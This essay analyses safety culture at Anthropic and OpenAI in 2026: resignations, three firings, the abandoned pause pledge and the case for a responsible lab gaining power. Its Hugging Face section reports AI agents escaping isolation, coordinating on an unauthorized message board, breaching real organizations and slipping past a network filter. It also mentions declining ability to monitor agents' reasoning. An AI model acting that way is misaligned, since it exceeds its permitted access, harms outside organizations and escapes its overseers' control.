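On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic earlier that year, announced on X that he was resigning because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not start in a private company's Slack. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he told *The Wall Street Journal* that its efforts were sincere. But he thought no company could build such AI systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to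 Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

Several colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that senior employees were generally the most concerned. He said developers continued because of commercial incentives and because they believed they were racing less responsible companies (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). Even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's *I Agree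 With Jacob* (2026).

None of this could have happened at Theranos, but much of what the colleagues endorsed was already accepted at Anthropic. Amodei put the chance that general AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20–30% in a 2022 memo quoted by Slashdot. An Anthropic researcher who says that AI could kill everyone is therefore conforming, much as Intel's engineers conformed by arguing. Coxon's real disagreement was with the conclusion that Anthropic must build the technology anyway, and neither Hubinger nor Marks endorsed that objection. A current employee publicly saying that the danger was exaggerated, or that OpenAI could be trusted as much as Anthropic, would be a better test of openness.

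### Researchers' influence on policy

Researchers have also changed what the labs do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. Anthropic's researchers complicated its attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

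OpenAI disputes part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that debate was good but that the company's positions followed from how fast its technology was advancing. Sources close to the companies also pointed to political backlash against AI, which would have pushed executives the same way. The researchers probably had some influence, but it is hard to separate from the effect of ordinary politics, and employees who take credit for a decision have a reason to overstate their part in it.

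### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had repeatedly mishandled sensitive information, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, in a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

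The three gave different accounts of their firings. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said his offense was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and denied sharing any secrets. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

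*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, which reportedly used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The three deny being the source.

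OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The internal design of a model is a valuable secret. When Anthropic gave METR staff access much like an employee's, it told its employees not to share model architectures with them. All three researchers had criticized AI companies in public for some time without losing their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

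But OpenAI has published no evidence, and the secret it was protecting was also a safety problem that the researchers had been raising internally. Similarly, a flaw in an unreleased Apple phone was both a legitimate secret and an embarrassment. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

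The dismissals could silence other employees whatever the motive was. An employee who doesn't know which rule her colleagues broke will probably avoid everything they did, including speaking frankly to auditors. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rule with an example of a violation, without revealing anything about the three people dismissed.

California's new law probably wouldn't protect anyone who took a concern to an outside researcher, since it covers only reports to officials and to people inside the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October, asking him to protect whistleblowers.

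### What an objector stands to lose

A leading AI researcher can object more easily than almost any other employee, because few people have the skills and rival labs want those who do. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep these researchers. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, nearly all of its employees were millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. But lawyers and office managers are much easier to replace than researchers, and may know just as much about a company's misconduct.

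Unvested stock, by contrast, discourages employees from resigning, and at Anthropic charitable pledges may strengthen this effect. A recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity, and mentioned that all the founders had done so. Suppose an engineer has $3 million of unvested stock and has pledged two-thirds of it to malaria charities. If she resigns, she loses $1 million and the charities lose $2 million. If she cares little about money, she could find the charities' loss harder to accept than her own.

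Confidentiality makes specific criticism much riskier than general criticism. Coxon could say, without disclosing any secret, that the labs were gambling with people's lives, but a researcher who thinks a particular design is dangerous may be unable to explain why without breaking a contract. Outsiders therefore hear many general warnings from lab employees but few details they can check.

Job offers from rivals also matter less to an employee who thinks the rivals are worse. Another lab might replace her lost stock, but she would be helping a company she considers less careful. If she leaves the industry, as Coxon did, her lab has one fewer worried employee. Marks said he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely. This is a good reason to stay, but it would apply almost as well at a company that had gone badly wrong.

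### The argument that a responsible company should gain power

The former Anthropic employee's summary, that it is responsible for a responsible company to acquire more power, was a caricature of an argument that takes five premises to state fairly.

1. Somebody will soon build extremely powerful AI, whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The companies at the front will have a large influence on how safely it happens.
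3. Anthropic is more careful than whoever would otherwise be at the front.
4. It will stay that way as it becomes richer and more powerful.
5. Its own efforts don't make the race much more dangerous.

Recent evidence supports the second premise. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. A small research group with no leading model could have recommended this for years without much effect. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the strategy was a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Zarkesh left Anthropic after almost two years, partly from doubt that the world was better off because the company existed. But *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) praises the company's published safety research, its work with politicians and its decision to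 delay its next large training run.

The numbers below are invented to show how much the other premises matter. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if Anthropic does, and that competing gives Anthropic a 50% chance of leading.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic stays out | 20% |
| It competes, and the race becomes no more dangerous | 15% |
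| It competes, and the faster race makes every risk a third larger | 20% |
| As above, but Anthropic's lead would cut the risk only to 15% before the increase, because it is less careful than it thinks | 23% |

If all five premises hold, Anthropic does a great deal of good by competing. If the last premise is moderately wrong, the benefit disappears, and if Anthropic has also overestimated how careful it is, its competing makes things worse.

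Zarkesh thinks the last premise is false, arguing that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers a better model to copy through its outputs, and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic has made cooperation harder by taking a hostile view of its competitors and China. Zarkesh offers no measurements, and nobody can observe how fast other developers would have moved without Anthropic.

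One weakness of the premise that Anthropic is more careful is that the company needs it to be true. Zarkesh points out that the more charitably Anthropic's employees see their competitors, the harder it becomes to justify their own work. An engineer who decides that OpenAI is fairly responsible may also have to conclude that she has spent two years speeding up a dangerous race. Other labs can also claim to be the most careful, and at most one of five companies can be right. Safety researchers disagree about whether it is Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

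Zarkesh also doubts that Anthropic can keep its standards as it gains power. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually it came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. Until recently, each change was toward competing more. A defender could say that the company learned more as it went along, but an organization that was only learning would sometimes have concluded that it should compete less. *Bloomberg*'s Parmy Olson, quoted in *The Week*, recalls that after Facebook went public in 2012, Zuckerberg kept invoking its mission of connecting people while the company introduced harmful ways to keep them scrolling.

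The first premise is the hardest for Anthropic to dispute, since no single lab can stop the others. But if several labs continue only because the others do, an agreement could stop them all. The executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to accept this.

The argument also has no stopping point, because any power a responsible company gains is a reason to want more. In November, Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, and described an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected this, saying that the story confused handing over government with automating particular tasks, and that nobody should sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. If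 he means this, the argument needs a sixth premise, that the people affected have agreed to Anthropic having so much power, and the company's carefulness can't establish that they have.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its 2023 pledge to stop training models without adequate safety measures. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, a founder, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company also blamed the lack of regulation and the science of testing models, which had turned out less clear-cut than it expected.

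Part of this was ordinary error. Anthropic wrote the pledge expecting that tests would plainly show when a model had become dangerous and that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. Neither happened, and correcting a mistaken assumption isn't necessarily self-deception.

Competition explains the timing better, and it is the reason the company gives. Keeping the pledge required no sacrifice while no model came near the pledge's limits, but by 2026 it could have meant Anthropic losing its competitive position. The new condition is also much less demanding, since a lab has to stop only if it believes it is far ahead.

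Competition seems to have made the pledge hard to keep, but it doesn't by itself explain why dropping it seemed right to people who thought AI might kill everyone. A company that cared only about money would probably not have made the pledge. One that feared AI but didn't think itself special could have kept it and used it to press for regulation. Kaplan's reason makes sense only if the world is worse off when Anthropic falls behind. That belief, the responsible-power argument, seems to have made the pledge easy to give up.

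Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, had resigned two weeks earlier. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He gave no specific reason, so his departure can't be counted as a protest against the new policy.

Anthropic's conduct since then is the best evidence that it hasn't simply lost its principles. It delayed a training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But it made these decisions after an alarming summer in which rivals were also slowing down, so they don't show what it would do alone.

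### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it.

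Ordinary error is a more likely cause of the poor containment than belief, because two labs with very different attitudes made similar mistakes. David Robinson, an important member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned in September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)). But Anthropic, whose staff are known for their pessimism, disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. Competition probably contributed at both labs, because a team in a hurry has less time to check that a test environment is sealed.

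OpenAI's response was mixed. It let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine records at its offices for six days, and it said on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks. On September 3 it began releasing Astra, its first model to reach the highest cybersecurity danger level in its safety framework. It limited the first release to selected organizations and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause and shelved the next version of Astra, saying it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

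OpenAI wouldn't have paused twice if it had thought only of competition, and complete trust in its mission would have made it hard to admit how serious the attack was. The release of Astra between the two pauses seems more driven by competition, though holding Astra back wouldn't have prevented the September incident, which involved a model in training. That incident suggests OpenAI had resumed training before its controls were good enough.

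Better channels for employees might not have helped much, because psychological safety helps bad news reach managers but doesn't make them give up a product. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. If so, the warning reached people who could act on it, and they went ahead. OpenAI says it agrees that monitoring is important and invests heavily in it.

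### What a volatile industry should do to a strong culture

Few industries change faster than AI, so the research on culture and performance gives no reason to expect steadier results from a lab whose employees agree with each other. March's model suggests that a lab that hires for belief will keep some mistaken beliefs for a long time. This prediction applies most clearly to Anthropic, which will probably adapt its products as quickly as anybody but be slow to revise beliefs that all its employees share, such as that its competitors can't be trusted. Zarkesh's experience fits this. Zarkesh writes in the letter that few people leave Anthropic, and describes recognizing the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

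A change in Anthropic's behavior could count against the prediction. In the autumn, OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs usually keep these figures private, and Zarkesh saw the release as an offer to agree on a common measure for slowing down. If Anthropic accepted a limit that made it lose its position, it would have revised a central belief quickly. A refusal would be much weaker evidence, since perplexity is a rough guide to danger and OpenAI may have chosen a measure that favors itself.

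Forecasts would be a more direct test. Anthropic's employees could anonymously estimate the chance that OpenAI will take particular actions within six months, such as giving evaluators full access or resuming training without them. Well-informed outsiders would answer the same questions. If the employees were consistently too pessimistic over several dozen questions, their shared belief would be distorting their judgment. If they did as well as the outsiders, Zarkesh would be wrong about them, and Anthropic would have a better case for its low opinion of OpenAI.
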